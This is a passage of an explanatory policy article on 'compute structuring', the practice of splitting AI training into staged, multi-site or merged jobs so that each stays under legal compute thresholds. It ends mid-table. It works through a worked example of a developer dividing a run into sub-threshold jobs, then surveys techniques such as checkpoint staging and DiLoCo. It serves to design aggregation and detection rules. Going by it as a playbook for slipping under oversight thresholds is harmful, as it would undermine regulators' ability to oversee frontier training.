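# Splitting a frontier AI training effort into smaller or dispersed pieces, and the rules for adding the pieces up

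## Compute limits and what it means to split a training effort

Some laws and treaty proposals regulate an AI model according to how much computation its developer used to train it. Below a set amount, called a compute threshold, the developer has few or no obligations. Above it, the developer has duties to notify, test and report, and the strictest proposals impose a ban. The threshold works only if someone can determine the total computation, which is difficult because a training effort can consist of many jobs, run months apart, in several data centers, on rented machines, by different companies or in different countries. A developer who declares every job separately may keep each one under the threshold and still end up with a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Whether this avoids the rules depends on the aggregation rule, the part of a law or treaty that specifies which pieces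 count together.

### How training uses computation

The AI models these rules address each consist of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, but also a month later, in another building or under another company's name. Using the trained model, for example to write text or code, is called inference and does not change the weights.

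Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes the total number of operations in a training run from the speed of the machine, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

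For most language models a good estimate of the total needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) also uses the figure of six operations per parameter per token, which combines a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass makes a prediction, using each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass computes how the error depends on each layer's weights and on the signals arriving from the layer before. These two calculations together take about 4N operations per token. Inference needs only the forward pass, so generating text takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of the compute needed to train on the same token.

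The formula fits dense models, in which every weight handles every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N should be the number of weights used per token. The formula also leaves out some of the compute needed to process very long texts. Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact counting method critical, since the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Their reasoning is less convincing for a developer who sizes each job to finish just under a compute threshold, because a ten percent error can then determine whether the job crosses it.

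Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and its prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, a cloud company can check it without seeing code or data, and because it rises with cost, a threshold keeps small firms out of scope. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a trigger for looking more closely at a model.

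Training compute is a crude proxy. Algorithms improve each year, so reaching the same ability takes less compute. By the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Some small models are also more dangerous than some large ones. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds only as a first filter, before tests on the model itself. They also see it as an advantage that compute is hard to dodge, because a developer who trains with less gets a weaker model. That is a good argument about developers who really use less, but it doesn't apply to one who uses the full amount and reports it in pieces.

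### The limits and their present status

The first US limit of this kind came in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, to report computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives two legally binding limits, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and both take effect at the start of 2027.

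The European limit became enforceable only recently. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Legislators also amended the AI Act during 2026. The Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

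Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much lower limits in a draft treaty, included in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability until it can proceed safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and restricts training. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and describe their limits as best guesses that need further study.

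| Rule | Limit | What it applies to | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A general-purpose model | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A frontier model | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
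| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | A training run | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP | A post-training run, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | A training run | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of chips | Registration and a place in a declared, monitored facility | Proposal |

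An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so their draft treaty counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

California's limit is 100 times the level at which the draft treaty bans a training run and 10,000 times the level at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both openly available. The draft treaty would have prohibited both training runs, though they fall below the European limit.

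### What a limit attaches to

The table mixes limits on different things, and a developer's best way of splitting depends on which one applies. A limit on a run covers a single training process. The treaty's 10^24 figure is a limit of this kind, though Scher and colleagues define a run broadly, as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a limit gives a developer a reason to end one run and start another. A limit on a model covers the computation behind one set of weights, however many runs it took. The European limit broadly works this way. This kind of limit makes it more attractive to combine separately trained models. A limit on an organization would cover everything one developer computes over a period, whichever models the computation went into. The developer would then gain nothing from either maneuver, but would have a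 reason to bring in affiliates, partners or shell companies.

A limit on cluster hardware restricts the speed of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a treaty can set its threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. Total FLOP is the rate multiplied by the running time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a single site just under the cluster limit would need about two years to reach 10^24. The obvious way for an evader to get there sooner is to use many sites.

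The essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects to any rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute per facility. It argues that developers would learn from the published threshold how finely to split their training, whether into three or four pieces or into millions. It also concedes that splitting is a serious technical challenge, because the sites must keep exchanging changes to billions of weights. The case for per-facility limits depends largely on how difficult this remains, which is an empirical question.

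A limit can also apply to states. Each party to the draft treaty would promise not to conduct training runs above the threshold or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. If a developer splits one effort across three countries, each government can say that nothing above the limit took place in its territory.

### The term "compute structuring"

This practice is called "structuring", a banking term for breaking up a transaction so that no part is large enough to trigger a report. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, appear to have been the first to apply the term to AI. They proposed that cloud companies verify who is behind very large purchases of compute, and warned that a customer might break a project into sub-projects below the reporting threshold. They thought a single provider could manage to spot one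 customer behind several of its accounts, but spotting a customer with accounts at several providers would require competitors to share information, which US antitrust law might restrict.

In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* used the word "structuring" for training runs divided among providers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) included recognizing workloads split across accounts, providers or clusters among its open challenges. By July 2025 the full phrase "compute structuring" was in use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) applied it to pieces that run in parallel at different cloud companies, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) follows that usage. Seferis and Fist give the widest list: work split into successive jobs, work spread over parallel jobs, and work disguised as something other than training.

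Seferis and Fist include the purpose of avoiding regulation in their definition. A counting rule is better served by a neutral definition, such as dividing or rearranging computing work in a way that keeps each piece below a threshold. Training across linked data centers may be a form of evasion, but it often has an innocent cause, such as a shortage of electricity. Kryś and colleagues note that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, that this much power is hard to find in one place, and that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centers each to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5.

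Leaving disguise aside, there are four ways to split the work:

- In staged training, one job trains the model up to a checkpoint and the next job, perhaps on other machines, continues from there.
- In multi-site training, several sites each train a copy of the model on part of the data and exchange updates from time to time.
- In combination, a developer trains separate models and then merges their weights, or trains a final model on their outputs, which is called distillation.
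- In reinforcement learning with remote generation, distant machines run the model to produce attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, and a central site trains on the scored results.

Unlike in the other cases, most of the dispersed work in remote generation is inference. A rule that counts only the operations spent on adjusting weights would leave that inference out. Remote generation is also comparatively easy to disperse. Kryś and colleagues judge post-training, the stage that includes this kind of reinforcement learning, particularly well suited to machines with slow connections between them.

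### A running example and a common measure of cost

Suppose a developer wants a dense model with 200 billion parameters and plans to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

about five times the figure for gpt-oss-120B. If H100 chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large run, the job occupies about 7,000 of them for 100 days. Sixteen chips would need some 120 years.

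Suppose also that a hypothetical law, cruder than any in the table, forbids any declared job above 10^25 FLOP but does not add jobs together. The developer's model would reach this limit after training on 8.3 trillion tokens, but the developer could comply by splitting the effort into three equal jobs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^22 FLOP, the same effort would take at least 2,400 jobs. Generating text with the model takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it could generate 25 trillion tokens before generation alone reached 10^25 FLOP.

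Three training jobs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each may not produce as good a model as one job of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Copies that rarely exchange updates drift apart, and separately trained models may learn the same things. Effective compute allows such losses to be compared across methods. It is the compute that one well-planned run at a single site would need to reach the same quality. Researchers can estimate it by training single-site models of several sizes, plotting their error against compute, and finding where the curve matches the split model's error. If the developer uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the result matches a single-site run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, splitting has wasted a quarter of the compute.

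The compute lost to splitting increases the number of jobs needed. If C is the effective compute the developer wants, T is the limit per job and e is the share of compute that survives splitting, the developer needs at least C/(eT) jobs, rounded up. In the running example, that is three jobs if nothing is lost. If e is 0.75, the developer must use 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and needs four jobs. If e falls as the number of jobs grows, an evader facing a low limit needs more compute than the simple division suggests.

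Estimates of effective compute depend on how quality is tested, because two models with the same prediction error can differ in how well they write code. At the largest scale, nobody is likely to pay to train the same model at a single site just for comparison, so estimates have to be extrapolated from smaller models. Many writers also use "effective compute" more broadly, to include gains from better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, but unsuitable as the first filter in a law because it is much harder to measure.

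A rule can succeed without making splitting impossible. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They consider a detection scheme effectively safe if it stretches training to three years or more, because by then the frontier will have moved on. A loss of effective compute also hinders the developer, who must make up for it with more chips or more time.

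## Training in stages from saved checkpoints

Staging is the easiest way to split a training effort, because long runs stop and restart anyway, and a developer can declare each restart as a new job. How much capability the final model loses depends on what each job carries over from the previous one and on whether the developer planned the jobs together.

### What passes from one stage to the next

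To resume training where it stopped, a job needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's weights. The optimizer is the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the direction and strength in which the weight should move to reduce the error) and one of their squares, and uses them to smooth and scale each step. The job also needs the current learning rate, a multiplier that sets the size of the steps, and its position in the data, so that it neither repeats nor skips text.

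Let s(t) stand for all of this at step t, and b(t) for the next batch of text. Each training step computes a new state from the old one:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), b(t))

The formula does not include the time between steps. If the developer saves the complete state and reloads it later, the next step has the same inputs as it would have had without the pause. Only small rounding differences remain, and these also occur between uninterrupted runs on different machines.

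Outsiders can also continue a run this way if the original developer publishes everything. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes resuming Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open research models, from their public checkpoints, using the learning rate from the saved optimizer files and picking up the text in its original order where each checkpoint had left off. Often an outsider gets less. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) treats having only the weights public as the realistic case, and the optimizer then has to rebuild its averages from nothing. So it is mainly the original developer, and partners who receive its files, who can continue a run seamlessly.

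### Stages planned separately

Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run, keep it high for a while, and anneal it (lower it toward zero) at the end. The model learns quickly at high rates, and low rates at the end let the weights settle and reduce the error. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve that depends on the total number of steps, so the developer must know the length of the whole effort in advance.

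Training in stages is harder when each stage runs a complete learning-rate schedule, because the first stage then ends with a rate near zero. If the next stage continues at that rate, the model learns very slowly. If the developer raises the rate again, or "re-warms" it, the larger steps undo some of what the model has learned. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints that had undergone different amounts of annealing (lowering the learning rate), each continuing at its own final rate. Those with less annealing reached a lower error on the new data. *Small LLMs* (2026) summarizes research finding that a high rate at the start of the new stage causes a sharp drop in performance, and that re-warming to only 10 to 20 percent of the earlier peak rate greatly reduces the drop.

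The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids most of this by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only at the end. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) used this schedule because a developer can reuse a checkpoint from the constant phase, annealing one copy to get a finished model and continuing to train another at the constant rate.

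A model that trains only on new data forgets some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier text into each new stage. A developer who divides one planned run can avoid the problem by drawing every stage from the same shuffled mixture. Ordering the data deliberately can even help. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models that started on text sorted by difficulty and then moved to shuffled text did better than models that saw shuffled text throughout.

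### Staged runs against a single run

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested an extreme form of staging. They sorted web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, into 114 portions by collection date, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the oldest portion for half of a 220-billion-token budget, then put it through 113 further stages of about a billion tokens each. For comparison, they trained a fresh model on 220 billion tokens from all the portions at once. Each of these runs took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. They also gave some staged runs twice as many tokens.

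| Run (3 billion parameters) | Total tokens | Extra loss on earlier months | Extra loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run on all months | 220 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Staged, new text only | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Staged, half of each stage replayed text | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Staged, new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Staged, half of each stage replayed text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |

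Loss is the prediction error on text the model has not seen. An extra loss of 0.024 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.4 percent lower on average. With equal compute, the staged models were slightly worse everywhere, and without replay they were clearly worse on older text. A model with 1 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. The figures are averages over the models from every month, including early ones that had seen far fewer tokens than the single run, so they somewhat overstate the gap between the finished models.

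Benchmark scores for the finished models are a cleaner test. The single run averaged 50.6 across 22 tasks. The best staged run with the same number of tokens scored below 49.9, and the staged runs with twice as many tokens scored between 48.8 and 50.1. Repeated runs differed by about 0.3 points, so the gap is small but probably real.

Li and colleagues also report that training in stages matched retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less compute. The retraining baseline was a series of seven new models, one roughly every two years, which used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The comparison shows that a company that must keep its model up to date saves money by continuing from the old one, but not that several stages are more efficient than a single run.

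The number of stages may not be the main cause of the gap. In another test, the researchers took the model trained only on the oldest portion and trained it on all the other months together in a single second stage. It reached 49.9, short of 50.6. Spending half the training budget on one month of web data seems to have a lasting effect, and a developer splitting an ordinary run has no reason to start that way. The best peak learning rate for the monthly stages was also only a thirtieth of the original peak, lower than earlier studies of longer stages had recommended. The best peak for re-warming apparently depends on the length of the stage.

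### Heavily trained checkpoints

A checkpoint can also be hard to improve because it has already had so much training. Liew and Kato trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters in two stages, in over 450 runs. The first stage used general web text. The second used code or mathematics, or returned to the web text with an enlarged model. One formula fitted the results best:

L = A · D1^(−α1) · D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

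L is the loss after both stages, D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other letters are fitted constants. A longer first stage lowers the starting point for the second, because D1^(−α1) shrinks. It also weakens the exponent on D2, so each further token in the second stage improves the loss less. This weakening was mild for continued pretraining on code, where leaving out the α3 term raised the typical error of the fit from 1.6 to 2.1 thousandths. It was strong for models that doubled in size between stages, where the same omission raised the error from 2.8 to 7.8 thousandths. The weakening persisted when the second stage started from a checkpoint in the constant phase, so re-warming cannot be the whole explanation.

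Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on only 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained checkpoint was better. In smaller controlled experiments, adding a fixed amount of random noise to a model's weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. The researchers concluded that long training makes the weights more sensitive to any later change. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

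The ratio of tokens to parameters probably matters more here than the number of tokens. OLMo-1B had reached about 3,000 tokens per parameter. *EvoLM* (2025), which trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, found that gains from general pretraining flatten at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter and that going further can hurt some later training. The 200-billion-parameter model in the running example ends at 100 tokens per parameter. If these results carry over to large models, this effect is unlikely to be a serious problem for the developer.

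The value of an earlier stage also depends on what the model is trained on next. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) assigns each checkpoint an "equivalent" compute, which is the amount a fresh run on the new data would need to reach the checkpoint's starting loss on that data. For a model with 8 billion parameters already trained on 6 trillion tokens, this was 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The 6ND estimate of the compute actually used is 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 400 times more. The smaller number is useful for choosing a learning rate, but a rule based on it would count almost none of the first stage's compute, even though the model keeps most of the general ability it gained in that stage.

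### Fine-tuning as a separate job

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by the same process as pretraining, but with different data and usually much less of it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe how a developer could exploit this similarity by training a model to just below a threshold, then running a second large job on general data and calling it fine-tuning. They cite an estimate that ordinary fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining. They propose ignoring fine-tuning up to 15 percent of the original compute and counting it above that, whether it is done in one job or several. Laws differ in how they treat these later stages.

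The 15 percent is a rounded 14.4 percent, and that number comes from a calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind derived in 2022 from ordinary pretraining runs. They judged from its data that test loss has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, and so took a fall of 2 percent as the smallest reliable improvement. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the necessary increase is

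0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4 percent.

This figure was calculated, not measured by fine-tuning a model. The calculation assumes that enough compute could bring the loss down to zero, whereas scaling laws normally include a floor, such as the E in Liew and Kato's formula. If half of a model's loss lies below the floor, a 2 percent fall in the total is a 4 percent fall in the part that training can still remove, and the same calculation gives 31 percent. For particular skills, however, the figure is too high. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

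A cutoff of 15 percent may still be a sensible administrative line between adapting a model and training it further. The provision that adds several jobs together matters more, because without it a developer could double the compute behind a model through five rounds of fine-tuning, each using just under 15 percent of the total compute so far.

### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a model between stages. The developer puts the trained weights into a bigger network and fills the added positions with copies of existing weights, zeros or random numbers. Some methods widen each layer, and others stack copies of whole layers on top. Training then continues on the larger model. The total compute for two stages is 6(N1·D1 + N2·D2), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in each stage.

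Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a trained model saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train one from scratch, and suggest lowering the thresholds for expanded models accordingly. The range comes from papers published between 2022 and 2024, mostly on small models. One study saved 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium and 44.7 percent on BERT-Base, two early language models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The 76 percent figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model, and the same method saved 39.2 percent on BERT-Base, so the higher figure should not be used to set a legal threshold for large language models.

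Newer tests found less benefit from growing a small trained model into a larger one. Mallik and colleagues grew language models to sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters and trained the enlarged models on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well, and the advantage of growing a model shrank once training went past 20 tokens per parameter. Liew and Kato likewise found that a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters was ahead at first, but that a model of the same size trained from scratch overtook it with enough training. Both comparisons leave out the compute used to train the small model, which makes expansion look better than it is.

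In the running example, the developer could use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters, double its size, and use the remaining 1.6 × 10^25 to train the enlarged model. That is enough for 13.3 trillion tokens, or 67 per parameter, which is well outside the range in which expansion clearly helped. Expansion may somewhat benefit a developer who already owns a suitable small model, but it offers little advantage over plain staging to one planning a large model from the start.

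### Staged model families

Companies routinely release models trained in stages. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and presented Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) describes K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, as a further-trained version of K3.

Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model whose weights are public. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three phases of continued pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning: a long phase mostly on code, a shorter one on very long texts and a brief one on selected coding tasks. The score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own test of programming tasks, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. Moonshot confirmed the connection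 in March 2026, in response to reports about it, and called it an authorized commercial partnership (Willison, 2026).

Cursor made its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same checkpoint. According to Cursor, 85 percent of the model's total compute went into the additional training and reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for its much smaller Llama-3-8B, its share was roughly 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's was roughly 1.6 × 10^25. The total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 8 trillion tokens. Part of Cursor's share presumably went into generating text for reinforcement learning, which some counting rules may leave out. Even so, Cursor probably did most of the computing.

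*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters continued training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The company used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time, and the final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, that run used at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's average score over 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5. About a third of the gain came from a single test of political neutrality, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, but performance on legal work improved broadly. A training stage far below the European and Californian limits can therefore noticeably change what a model is good at.

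### Three stages of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer in the running example divides the 20 trillion tokens equally among three stages to stay under the hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP per job. Each stage takes about 33 days on 7,000 H100 chips.

| Stage | Tokens in the stage | FLOP in the stage | FLOP so far | Tokens per parameter so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 33 |
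| 2 | 6.7 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 67 |
| 3 | 6.7 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 100 |

The total passes 10^25 FLOP a quarter of the way through the second stage, but each job stays below the limit. If the developer transfers the complete training state between jobs and keeps to one learning-rate schedule and one shuffled set of data, the three jobs are equivalent to a single run with two pauses. The share of compute that remains useful after splitting, e in the earlier formula, is then 1, apart from the time spent saving and loading files. A lower limit would hardly change this. At 10^22 FLOP per job, the developer would need 2,400 jobs of about an hour each and would end with the same model.

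A developer who wants a finished model to release after each stage uses a little more compute. If annealing takes a tenth of a stage's compute, annealing a spare copy after the first and second stages adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP that does not contribute to the final model, so e falls to 0.94. The two longer jobs each reach 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under the limit.

The measured losses come from much less favorable conditions than those in the example. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, staged models trained on 440 billion tokens scored slightly below a single run on 220 billion, which puts e under 0.5 on those benchmarks. On held-out web text, doubling the compute almost closed the gap, so e was close to 0.5. These runs used at most 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 3,000 times less than the example, and trained in 114 stages in strict date order. If the developer in the example did lose half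 of the compute this way, the model would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and five declared jobs instead of three.

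## Training one model at several sites at once

Staging spreads a training effort over time, which doesn't help a developer whose chips sit in scattered clusters, each too small to finish the work in a useful period. That developer has to train at several sites at once. In the running example, three sites with about 2,300 H100 chips each would need the same 100 days as one site with 7,000, and each of the three would perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the sites have to keep exchanging updates, and the loss of capability depends mainly on how many sites there are and how often they exchange them.

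### Why ordinary training exchanges updates at every step

Data-parallel training is the usual way to train one model on many chips. Each group of chips keeps its own copy of the weights and computes a gradient from its share of every batch of text. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

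This only works if the exchange takes place at every step, and each exchange is as large as the model. For a model with 200 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 400 gigabytes per copy. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates by simulation that sites training a 405-billion-parameter model would need a connection of about 324 gigabits per second to keep their chips computing 95 percent of the time. Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take some 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 exchanges would take about eight days.

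Working in lockstep also makes a run fragile. *Agora* (2026) explains that a step cannot finish until every participant is done, so one slow or broken device holds up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Companies with no interest in avoiding a compute threshold therefore also want to make devices less dependent on one another, and they have done much of the research.

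### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of low-communication training, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"). It builds on federated averaging, an older technique in which separate devices train on their own data and average the results. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, training proceeds in rounds:

1. All sites start the round with the same weights.
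2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends the difference to the others or to a central server.
4. The sites or the server average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting weights. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

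With M sites, and θ standing for the weights, the exchange is

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the plain average of the copies. The researchers got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. If H is 1 and both optimizers are of the simplest kind, the method is equivalent to data-parallel training. If the sites exchange nothing until the end, it becomes a form of weight merging.

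The first experiments were small. After a shared start at a single site, eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters each trained for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, a form of prediction error.

| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batches eight times larger | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
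| DiLoCo, eight copies | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data-parallel training that used the same compute and time, which is the result people usually quote. For effective compute, the right comparison is a longer run at a single site with the same total compute. That run reached a perplexity of 14.72, against 15.02 for DiLoCo with 8 copies. Adding copies had diminishing returns, as going from 8 to 64 took eight times as much compute and lowered perplexity only to 14.96. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by just 2.9 percent.

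### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo exchanges updates rarely, but each exchange still covers the whole model, and the chips wait for it to finish. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, exchanging every 100 steps reduces the bandwidth needed for the 405-billion-parameter model only about tenfold, from 324 to 34 gigabits per second.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) makes three changes to reduce the waiting. The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time on a rotating schedule, keep training while a fragment is in transit, and shorten each number they send to 4 bits. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Larger models don't need much faster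 links, because the computation in each step grows faster than the amount of data to send. But the changes seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when only the overlap was added to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after 500 to 900 steps, and concludes that dividing the model into fragments keeps training stable.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep the same pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, lets each site train without waiting for the others. A central program collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready, after a short grace period for slower ones. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, then sends back the updated fragment. A site that fails can catch up when it returns. In a test that mixed two generations of chips, the average score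 on image tasks was 37.6 when all eight sites waited for each other, 25.7 when none waited, and 37.0 with the grace period.

The Google team also simulated hardware failures at the rate expected with 1.2 million chips, while training a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Decoupled training kept 88 percent of the computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for data-parallel training that drops failed machines and continues. Test scores were about the same. In another test, the number of sites rose temporarily from 4 to as many as 16. With the same total compute, training took 38 percent less time and the model was no worse. Because sites can join during a run, a list of sites given to a regulator beforehand may be out of date a week later, even if the developer is honest.

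*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 on benchmarks with decoupled training and 64.4 with data-parallel training.

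### The loss from splitting

The best measurements of the penalty come from the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues. They trained models of nine sizes with data-parallel training and with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens under both methods. The table shows how much higher the loss was with DiLoCo.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
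|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
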